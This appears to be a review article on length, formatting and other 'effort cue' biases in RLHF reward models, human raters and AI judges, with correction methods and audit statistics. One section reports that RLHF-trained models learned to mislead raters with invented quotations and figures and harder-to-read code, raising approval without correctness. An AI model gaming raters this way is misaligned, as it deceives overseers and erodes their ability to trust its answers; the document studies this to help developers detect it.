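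The researchers then replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, nearly as often as the model trained with the real reward model (58%). Results were also close on the other two datasets. The raters were simulated with OpenAI models, which may have had a length bias of their own.

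But length does not fully explain these wins. On WebGPT questions, the model trained on the length rule wrote only 118 tokens on average. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model wrote more descriptive text.

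Later reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. The oldest strongly favoured long answers, but the four newer ones tended to mark long correct answers down. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Feedback can still make answers much longer, as it did for one chatbot in RSI Arena.

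### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that RLHF can make errors harder to catch. The study measured whether raters judged answers to be correct, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, all experienced readers, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

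The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one learned from people's earlier judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They did not have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other. In all three cases, RLHF raised approval but barely changed how often the models were right.

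| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model did not face harder questions than the earlier version.

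If the model's correctness stayed exactly the same, the first two columns of figures show that raters got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept every answer. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so practically all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approvals went to wrong answers. With the other reading reward, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

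The raters spent at least as much time on the models' answers after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds instead of 540).

The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and figures, which look like effort cues. One rater wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often, which removed a clue that raters had been using. The programming model, however, wrote less readable code with fewer helper functions. Raters had to rely more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed them all. Wen and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so their experiment can't show how much each one misled people.

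Rewarding the models for correct answers instead made them more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the flawed reward, not RLHF itself. However, the models were small and the raters had little time. More capable models might gain more real skill from the same training, but their remaining errors might be harder to find.

### Balancing the data

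Developers can try to remove length bias before training the reward model. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they deleted pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost. Another method kept the original pairs and added new ones that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question. These added pairs train the reward model to take relevance into account.

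The table shows how often each reward model predicted the preferred answer, with the correlation between length and score in brackets.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |

Balancing the data removed most of the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but the WebGPT reward model then did little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. A reward model may still learn the correlation from a small number of easy pairs, even when the data is balanced overall.

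Balancing did work well in one case, on Stack. The language model trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer instead of 257, and simulated raters preferred its answers 57% of the time. The mismatched pairs roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, without making predictions worse.

### Giving length its own model

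Shen and colleagues kept all the data and trained two reward models together, a main one with about 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. They trained the small model at a higher learning rate on text blurred with random noise, so it could pick up simple features like length more easily than meaning. Training combined the two models' scores to predict each vote. Once the small model accounted for the effect of length, training put less pressure on the main model to learn it. The researchers then used only the main model for RLHF.

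For one language model, ordinary RLHF made answers 34% longer on average, while the corrected version made them 14% longer. Human judges preferred the corrected model to the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, though Shen and colleagues compared only a limited number of answers. The small model may also have learned features other than length that survive the noise, including some that make answers better.

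### Fitting the effect of length

The simplest way to correct a reward score for length is to subtract a fixed amount for every token. This assumes that each extra token inflates the score equally. In *Bias Fitting*, Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the relationship between length and reward from data. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small second model that predicted the first model's scores from length alone. Scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

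The method does not subtract this curve from the scores. Instead, it continues to train the reward model with an extra term in the loss:

loss = preference loss + |correlation between the reward score and the score predicted from length|

The reward model still has to predict votes, but it is now penalized if its scores follow the curve. Training switches between the two models every eight steps so that the curve stays up to date as the scores change.

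The researchers measured how often the reward models agreed with raters when the preferred answer was longer and when it was shorter.

| Reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

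The correction made the reward models much more even, with little change in overall agreement. Zhao and colleagues then used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained language models directly on those labels. With the corrected Qwen reward model, answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and their length-adjusted win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

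But the extra term penalizes any correlation between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and that the right correlation may not be zero. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, a reward model can reach zero correlation only by undervaluing some useful detail.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues changed a trained reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers looked for the direction in that space that separates long answers from short ones.

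They asked Llama-3.1-8B to solve school mathematics problems many times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at greater length. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. To find the direction, they subtracted the average point for the short correct solutions from the average point for the long ones. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the point for a new answer, the correction is

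corrected h = h − (p · h)p

This removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged. The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected point.

The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Short correct, before | Short correct, after | Long correct, before | Long correct, after |
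|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa scored well when the correct solution was long mostly because it chose the longer text. After the correction, it did slightly worse than guessing whether the correct solution was long or short, so it apparently could never recognise correct solutions. The four newer models tended to choose the shorter text, and the correction raised their scores for long correct solutions without lowering their scores for short ones. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance.

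Llama-3.1-8B may have added mistakes when it expanded the solutions, in which case some of the newer models' low scores for long solutions were justified.

The correction changed performance on other tests only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

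Fein and colleagues also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but could not remove it as cleanly. When they removed the direction for agreement, the reward models often became less likely to favour a wrong answer suggested by the user, but also less likely to favour a right one.

### How one correction can strengthen another bias

A reward model that no longer favours length can still favour other features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting the reward for one feature can push a language model further toward another, even if the reward for the second stays the same. This happens because the features are linked in the answers the model writes.

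Suppose that a reward model favours both length and a confident tone, and that each reward alone would raise its own feature by 1 standard deviation during training. In the original model's answers, the two have a correlation of −0.5, because long answers contain more caveats. If both features follow a normal curve, the formula for the ideal result gives these changes:

with both rewards: confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

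without the length reward: confidence rises by 1

The reward for length had favored caveats, which limited the rise in confidence. Removing that reward makes answers shorter, as intended, but doubles the rise in confidence. If the correlation in the original model were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise from 1.5 to 1.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The results of that test would be the same in both cases, because they do not depend on which language model the developers train afterwards. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four original models for which one reward model and one correction give identical test results but lead to different outcomes:

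- The trained model improves, and no other unwanted feature changes.
- It improves, but another unwanted feature changes too.
- Another unwanted feature changes, and the model does not improve.
- No other unwanted feature changes, but the model gets worse because the correction went too far.

No score based only on the fixed set can distinguish these outcomes, even if someone knows the true quality of every answer in it. The researchers also prove that developers can distinguish them by comparing models trained with and without the correction, if they measure both true quality and the other unwanted features.

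### Experiments on substitution

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and repeated the training four times at each level. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
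| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. RLHF without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline.

It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The model may have lost accuracy mainly because it wrote less, which would be closer to overcorrection. Skywork-Llama-8B was also an odd choice for a length penalty, since it already tended to give long correct solutions lower scores in the mathematics test and scored longer answers only slightly higher on ordinary requests. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm, but a correction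 better suited to the reward model might not.

A second test used an earlier method that estimates how reward rises with length and adjusts the scores. Across all requests together, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same request, and in those comparisons four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of those four, the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction.

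Length may be linked to sycophancy too. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a penalty on length could encourage models to side with users. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change reliably.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test every correction by training a language model with it, or by having the corrected reward model pick the best of many answers. They also recommend using at least two different original models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 earlier studies they reviewed reported enough to show that a correction had worked without strengthening another bias. The recommended test can detect changes only in the features that developers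 measure.

### Why the votes are not enough

Anyone applying any of these corrections has to decide how much of the preference for length is undeserved. Votes alone can't show this, because raters who like length and raters who like useful detail can vote the same way. Subtracting the effect of length makes the reward more accurate if raters were favoring length itself, but it trains the model to leave out useful detail if that was what they liked.

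The correlation between length and reward is no better a guide to bias. On RewardBench2, the four newer reward models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, but in the mathematics test they marked down long correct solutions. Fein and colleagues could recognise these lower scores as a bias because they knew which solutions were correct. After their correction, the correlations on RewardBench2 stayed about the same or rose slightly. Aiming for a correlation of zero would have pushed the models in the opposite direction, towards lower scores for longer answers.

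Developers therefore need evidence of quality that does not come from the same votes. Answer keys and software tests can provide it for mathematics and programming, but it is much harder to get for personal advice or essays. This evidence also has to cover the trained model's own answers, because new kinds of flawed answers may appear during training. Developers can read a sample of these answers, but Wen and colleagues warn that a model that misleads raters may mislead its developers too. Collecting better ratings would reduce the problem at its source but can't repair existing datasets.

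### Cues that leave no trace in the text

These methods work on stored text, usually just the request and the two answers. Developers can count the words in those answers years later. They can also count headings and bold phrases if they saved the formatting marks, and study a reasoning trace if they saved it.

The text of an answer doesn't show how long the rater waited for the first word, how fast the text streamed, or whether a "thinking" message was on the screen. A saved reasoning trace doesn't show whether the rater opened it. The length of an answer gives only a rough idea of how long it took, because speed also depends on the model and how busy the server was.

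Delays can still affect what a reward model learns if slower models also write in a different style. With a record of the delays, developers could include them when they train the reward model:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + w × (A's delay − B's delay))

Training would estimate the weight w together with the reward scores. Developers would then leave out the delay term when they used the reward model, much as Shen and colleagues discarded their small model. But if the slower model also tends to write better answers, w may include some of the effect of quality, and leaving out the delay term will remove that part as well as the effect of waiting.

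This requires the rating software to save the times of the request, the first word and the last word. The software also has to record whether the text streamed and what else the rater saw, including any "thinking" message or open reasoning panel.

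## How can ratings be collected so that effort cues do not sway them?

When collecting ratings, developers can prevent some of these distortions by changing what raters see, what they have to decide or what they earn. In the table, direct evidence comes from experiments that compared people's ratings with and without the change, or something close to it. Indirect evidence comes from studies of related questions.

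| Change | Evidence from human raters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show both answers at the same moment | Direct for streaming, indirect for the wait before the first word | Longer waits and fewer votes |
| Show plain text | Direct, but from two people | Code, tables and instructions become harder to read |
| Compare answers of similar length | Direct | Useful detail may earn less credit |
| Hide the reasoning until a first verdict | Indirect | Two verdicts per answer |
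| Ask about correctness separately | Direct, with mixed results | More time per answer |
| Provide references or web search | Direct | More time, and someone has to find good sources |
| Pay for correct verdicts | Indirect | Someone has to know the right answers |

### Showing both answers at the same moment

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers while they worked. The software suggests two ways to complete a piece of code, and the programmer accepts one or keeps typing. It shows neither suggestion until both are finished, so a faster model has no advantage.

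When two suggestions appear together, the slower model sets the wait for both, and people were less likely to accept either one after a longer wait. Chi and colleagues cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by choosing fast pairs of models more often, but this meant fewer comparisons for slow models. A reasoning model can take a minute or more, and many volunteers might leave before they vote.

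On compar:IA, the two answers only have to start together, which takes less time, but they can still finish at different times. A site could instead store both finished answers and replay them at the same speed. That would also prevent the penalty that Chen and colleagues found for an instant answer shown next to a streaming one.

### Removing the formatting

*Judging the Judges* includes a very small version of the experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues called for. Two people, one of them the study's author, compared 30 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one had headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other was plain prose. The two raters chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily be chance, and agreed with each other on only about half of the pairs.

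A sample of two people can't show how crowd workers or voters behave. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both human and AI judges.

Plain text also removes layout that helps people follow instructions or read code. Putting both answers into the same simple layout would keep some of that benefit. Either way, raters would be judging the text and not the product, because users will see the answers with their original formatting.

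### Matching lengths

AlpacaEval, a test from 2023, compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of reference answers from GPT-4. The references averaged 363 words, so a model that wrote briefly was usually compared with longer answers. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed a variant called AdapAlpaca. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each request, one for each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The test compares each of the model's answers with the reference in the same length band.

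They also had people vote under both systems. The table shows how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to the reference when the model was told to write in a certain way.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Fixed reference | Reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths cut the gap between the first and last rows from about 56 points to 29, but length bias may not account for all of that drop. A reference under 200 words usually contains less information than one of 363 words, so the concise answers were also being compared with less informative references. Like style control, matching lengths removes the reward for useful detail along with the reward for padding.

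The bands are also so wide that answers of 40 and 190 words count as a match, which may be one reason the concise answers still lost most of their comparisons. Hu and colleagues add that writing an answer to fit a word limit can change its meaning or quality.

They argue that their method is better than the statistical length adjustment of Dubois and colleagues because GPT-4's verdicts with matched references came within about a point of the human votes. The length-adjusted score for the concise answers was 35.2%, compared with 10.8% from people. But if people favoured length, a good adjustment should produce scores that differ from their votes, so agreement with those votes doesn't show which method is fairer.

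Developers could generate several answers to each request and give raters pairs that are already close in length, so nobody would have to lengthen or shorten any answer. Developers would learn little from these ratings about how long an answer should be, so they would have to decide that some other way.

### Hiding the reasoning until a first verdict

A rater could first judge the answer alone, then see the reasoning and revise the verdict if they wished. Comparing the two verdicts would show how often the reasoning made raters more or less accurate.

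Hiding the reasoning altogether could make ratings less accurate. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw the raw trace, but fewer right ones. Another alternative to a one-sided explanation is to show raters arguments for and against the answer, as that study did.

Raters may also be reluctant to change their first verdict. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an AI system usually rejected its advice even when it was right. Raters who have already rejected a correct answer might similarly ignore sound reasoning. Developers could check for this by showing some raters the reasoning from the start.

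### Asking about correctness separately

Separate questions let developers see what a rater thought about accuracy, clarity and usefulness, which they cannot tell from a single score. Elhassan and colleagues, for example, could tell that many clinicians' votes were unrelated to safety only because the clinicians had also scored harmlessness.

However, asking about accuracy separately does not make people check it, as the ratings from Wu and Aji's crowd workers showed. Hosking and colleagues had more success when they asked people to mark specific errors. A detailed rubric gives people more specific things to check, but the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study distinguished better answers from worse ones less often with a rubric than when they chose between the answers.

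*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes such instructions from a project with more than 6,400 raters and about 40,000 comparisons. Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They also tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". They say which answer they prefer, and how strongly, only after completing these steps.

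Raters are usually not supposed to let verbosity directly affect which answer they choose. Instead, they should penalise irrelevant detail under coherence and missing information under correctness. When two answers are tied on everything else, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. This tie-break rule could matter a lot, because effort cues have the most influence when answers are close in quality. Lambert shows a ChatGPT comparison in which the two replies are almost the same, so a rater has little to go on except small differences in presentation.

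The verbosity score doesn't separate padding from useful detail, since a long answer gets a 5 under the guidelines whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Raters are also instructed to generally prefer an answer that is easier to read because of its paragraphs, lists or tables, and a major difference in formatting can justify the strongest preference, so raters who follow the guidelines will reward formatting on purpose.

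It is hard to tell whether the instructions about length work. Raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and 31.2% of the justifications contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". The share was 46.5% in the previous version of the dataset, but those justifications were more than twice as long, so they had more room for such words. A rater may also write "thorough" to praise the content, or "concise" because of the rule for ties. A proper test would randomly split raters into two groups and give both the same pairs, with the rule about length included for only one group.

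The question can't be answered from the project's high agreement between raters (0.89, where 1 is perfect) either, because the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each comparison. This removes careless ratings, but if most raters prefer long answers, it will preserve that preference and may discard ratings from those who don't share it.

### References, search and pay

Sources make it easier to check an answer. In a study by Si and colleagues, Wikipedia passages made people more accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, but people took more than twice as long to use them as to use the AI's explanation. Raters on the HelpSteer3 project could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools.

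Raters could use a reference answer more quickly than several sources. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, gives AI judges a human-written answer but withholds it from human raters, so its human ratings don't show whether a reference answer would help people. A reference answer might introduce a new bias if raters marked down good answers that took a different approach.

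Giving raters tools has limits too. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers could run the code they were judging, but some wrong programs passed every test the programmers tried.

Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to check. In experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, participants earned more for correct verdicts but still accepted many wrong answers. Everyone in each experiment had the same offer, so the results don't show how much worse they would have done for a flat fee.

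A developer can pay this way only for questions with known answers. Mixing a few unmarked ones into the ordinary work would encourage raters to be careful throughout. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would be cheaper, but it would reward them for sharing the majority's biases.

### An audit that changes one cue

Developers can measure how much an effort cue sways their own raters with a randomised audit. Suppose the cue is padding:

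1. Choose 400 questions with known answers, and collect a right answer to half of them and a wrong answer to the other half.
2. Write a padded version of each answer, and have someone check that it adds no fact, reason or warning.
3. Give each rater 20 answers to different questions. Ten should be right and ten wrong, with half of each group padded. Choose at random which answers the rater sees in which version.
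4. Ask whether each answer is correct.

It is hard to change one cue in an answer without changing others. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that a longer rewrite can change an answer's fluency or style even if it adds no information. An audit of another cue therefore has to keep length the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this in a test for AI judges, which changes one irrelevant feature at a time in answers from HelpSteer3.

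The same design works for preferences. Raters compare either the original or the padded answer with the same answer from another model, and the audit measures how much padding changes the answer's share of the votes. This is closer to ordinary voting than a direct comparison between the two versions would be.

### How many judgments the audit needs

Suppose that raters accept about 50% of the unpadded wrong answers, and the developer wants to detect a change of 5 percentage points. The usual 5% significance level means accepting a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of judgments for each version is then

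n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The first two numbers are the normal-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when half of the verdicts are "yes", and the formula adds this once for each version. The 0.05 is the change to detect. Because it is squared, detecting a change half as large would take four times as many judgments.

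The audit has four groups (right and wrong answers, each with and without padding), so it needs 6,280 judgments in total, which 314 raters could provide by judging 20 answers each. By the same formula, a study with 100 judgments per group, like that of Palod and colleagues, has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 20 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but some people accept almost everything and others are hard to please. Ten judgments from one rater therefore contain less information than one judgment from each of ten raters. If each rater saw only padded or only unpadded answers, the developer would have to multiply the number of judgments by

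1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater in a group, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and the audit needs about 456 raters instead of 314. With ρ = 0.2, it needs about 880.

The design above avoids most of this problem because every rater judges both padded and unpadded answers. A lenient rater raises acceptance in both groups, so the leniency cancels out. But raters may differ in how much padding sways them, and those differences do not cancel out. If they are large, the audit needs more raters, and extra judgments from the same people will help less.

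Collecting many verdicts on a few answers causes the same problem as collecting many from a few raters. A thousand verdicts on five answers mostly show how people react to those five. The audit therefore uses 400 answers, each with about eight verdicts per version. The analysis should account for repeated verdicts from the same rater and on the same answer, for example with a statistical model that includes differences between raters and between answers.

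### Reading the result

The developer should report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, and then calculate discrimination (d′) and response bias (c):

d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. The table shows three possible results, using invented figures.

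| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without padding | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| With padding, result A | 65% | 45% | 0.51 | −0.13 |
| With padding, result B | 65% | 40% | 0.64 | −0.07 |
| With padding, result C | 60% | 45% | 0.38 | −0.06 |

In result A, padding makes raters more willing to accept any answer. In result B, it helps them recognise right answers, which would be surprising for filler but is quite possible for visible reasoning. In result C, it makes only wrong answers more convincing.

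Telling these results apart takes more data than detecting a change for right or wrong answers alone, because the developer has to compare the two changes, and the random error in that comparison has twice the variance. Detecting a 5-point difference between the changes takes about 3,140 judgments in each of four groups, or about 12,560 in total.

Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. With 1,570 judgments per group, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. If padding seemed to raise acceptance by 1 point, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 4.5.

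### Are AI judges less swayed?

An AI judge usually receives finished texts, so waiting times and streaming can't influence it, but the other cues are still present. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI models in an experiment much like the audit. The models judged answers to 180 questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. Only the explanation changed, while the image, question and answer stayed the same. The table shows the average results.

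| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

This is close to result A. The explanations lowered c by about 0.4 but hardly changed d′, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

The effect seems to depend on what the explanation contains. Cai and colleagues also tried generic text that looked like an explanation but did not support the answer, and it made the models slightly less willing to accept the answer. Explanations copied from other questions made them much less willing. The models were apparently responding to arguments for the particular answer.

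The effect of explanations varied widely between models. The smallest, Qwen3-VL-2B, accepted 73% of the wrong answers when they came with a plain justification, up from 33% without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without. The other models were sometimes swayed even on questions they could answer. On a set of easy questions that the models answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

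In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided justification also made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance of wrong answers rose more among the 14 models, but the questions differed too much and the human groups were too small to conclude that AI judges are easier to mislead than people.

### AI judges and padding

*Judging the Judges* tested five AI models as judges in 2025 on padded answers and on answers cut short. The padding score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. The second column shows the scores when the judge first had to analyse both answers step by step. For the third column, the judge also scored five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then repeated the whole process with the answers in the opposite order.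 If the two verdicts differed, the pair counted as a tie.

| Judge | Padding score, simple instructions | Step by step | Combined method | Complete answer chosen over cut one, simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 96% |
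| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini Pro clearly preferred the longer answers. With only 50 pairs, a score can be off by as much as 0.27, so the other three models' results with simple instructions could be due to chance. Gemini Flash wrote the padding, and in 16 pairs its "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The scores therefore measure preference for the longer text, which was not always the padded one.

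Neither method reliably reduced the preference for longer answers. GPT-4o had no clear preference when given simple instructions, but favoured longer answers when told to analyse carefully. A request for analysis may lead a judge to look for points in an answer's favour, and a longer answer offers more of them.

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Judge*, found the same preference in models that judge speech. They turned text conversations from Chatbot Arena into audio, and when people had rated two answers as tied, all the models tested tended to choose the longer one. Even so, GPT-4o-Audio, one of these models, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.90 with human rankings. The bias mostly affected close pairs and didn't favour particular systems. A judge can therefore rank systems reliably and still be a poor source of training data, because a reward model could learn the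 judge's preference for length.

In older tests, people favoured longer answers at least as much as AI judges did. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, both favoured the longer answer, people slightly more. But the longer answers may have been better, so this comparison doesn't measure bias.

### AI judges and formatting

Formatting influenced the judges in *Judging the Judges* more than padding did. On the 30 pairs that the two people had also judged, four of the five models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the people's 57%. The preference was strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing. Claude chose the formatted version every time for mathematics but had no overall preference for stories and poems. Headings and lists may improve technical answers, so some of this preference could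 be justified.

Step-by-step analysis reduced Claude's preference for formatted answers from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale from −1 (never choosing the formatted version) to 1 (always choosing it). The combined method had mixed results. The study recommends giving both answers the same formatting before an AI judge compares them, which is easy to do with stored text and does not inconvenience human readers.

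### Instructions for AI judges

Cai and colleagues tested five kinds of instruction on ten of their models. The two most effective were to be conservative and to answer the question before judging. They raised the rate of rejecting wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively, compared with judging the explained answers without these instructions. The instruction to be conservative improved one model by 22.7 percentage points but made another slightly worse. Explanations raised the scores of wrong answers more when they were merged with the answer into a single text than when the judge saw the two separately.

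Models built to reason may be less affected by some cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a "thinking" mode made AI judges less prone to every bias it tested, including the preference for longer answers. The padding scores above, which seem to conflict with this, show the effect of an instruction to analyse the answers rather than of a reasoning mode.

Reasoning models used as judges may have a weakness of their own, since phrases that imitated reasoning significantly influenced their verdicts in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Special instructions reduced the biases tested in that study by up to 19% on preference questions and 14% on factual questions. Asking the judge to reflect on its verdict reduced them by up to 10% and 16%, respectively. These are maximums, so typical reductions were presumably smaller.

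Researchers often measure such improvements by how often a judge agrees with human votes. The combined method in *Judging the Judges* raised Claude's agreement from 58% to 69.5%, although its preference for longer answers did not fall. If the voters liked long answers, copying that preference would count as an improvement. The study also used 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and the worse one had some superficial appeal. On these, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's score from 74% to 87%, while the combined method lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Testing whether an AI judge resists effort cues therefore requires answers of known quality, as it does with human raters.
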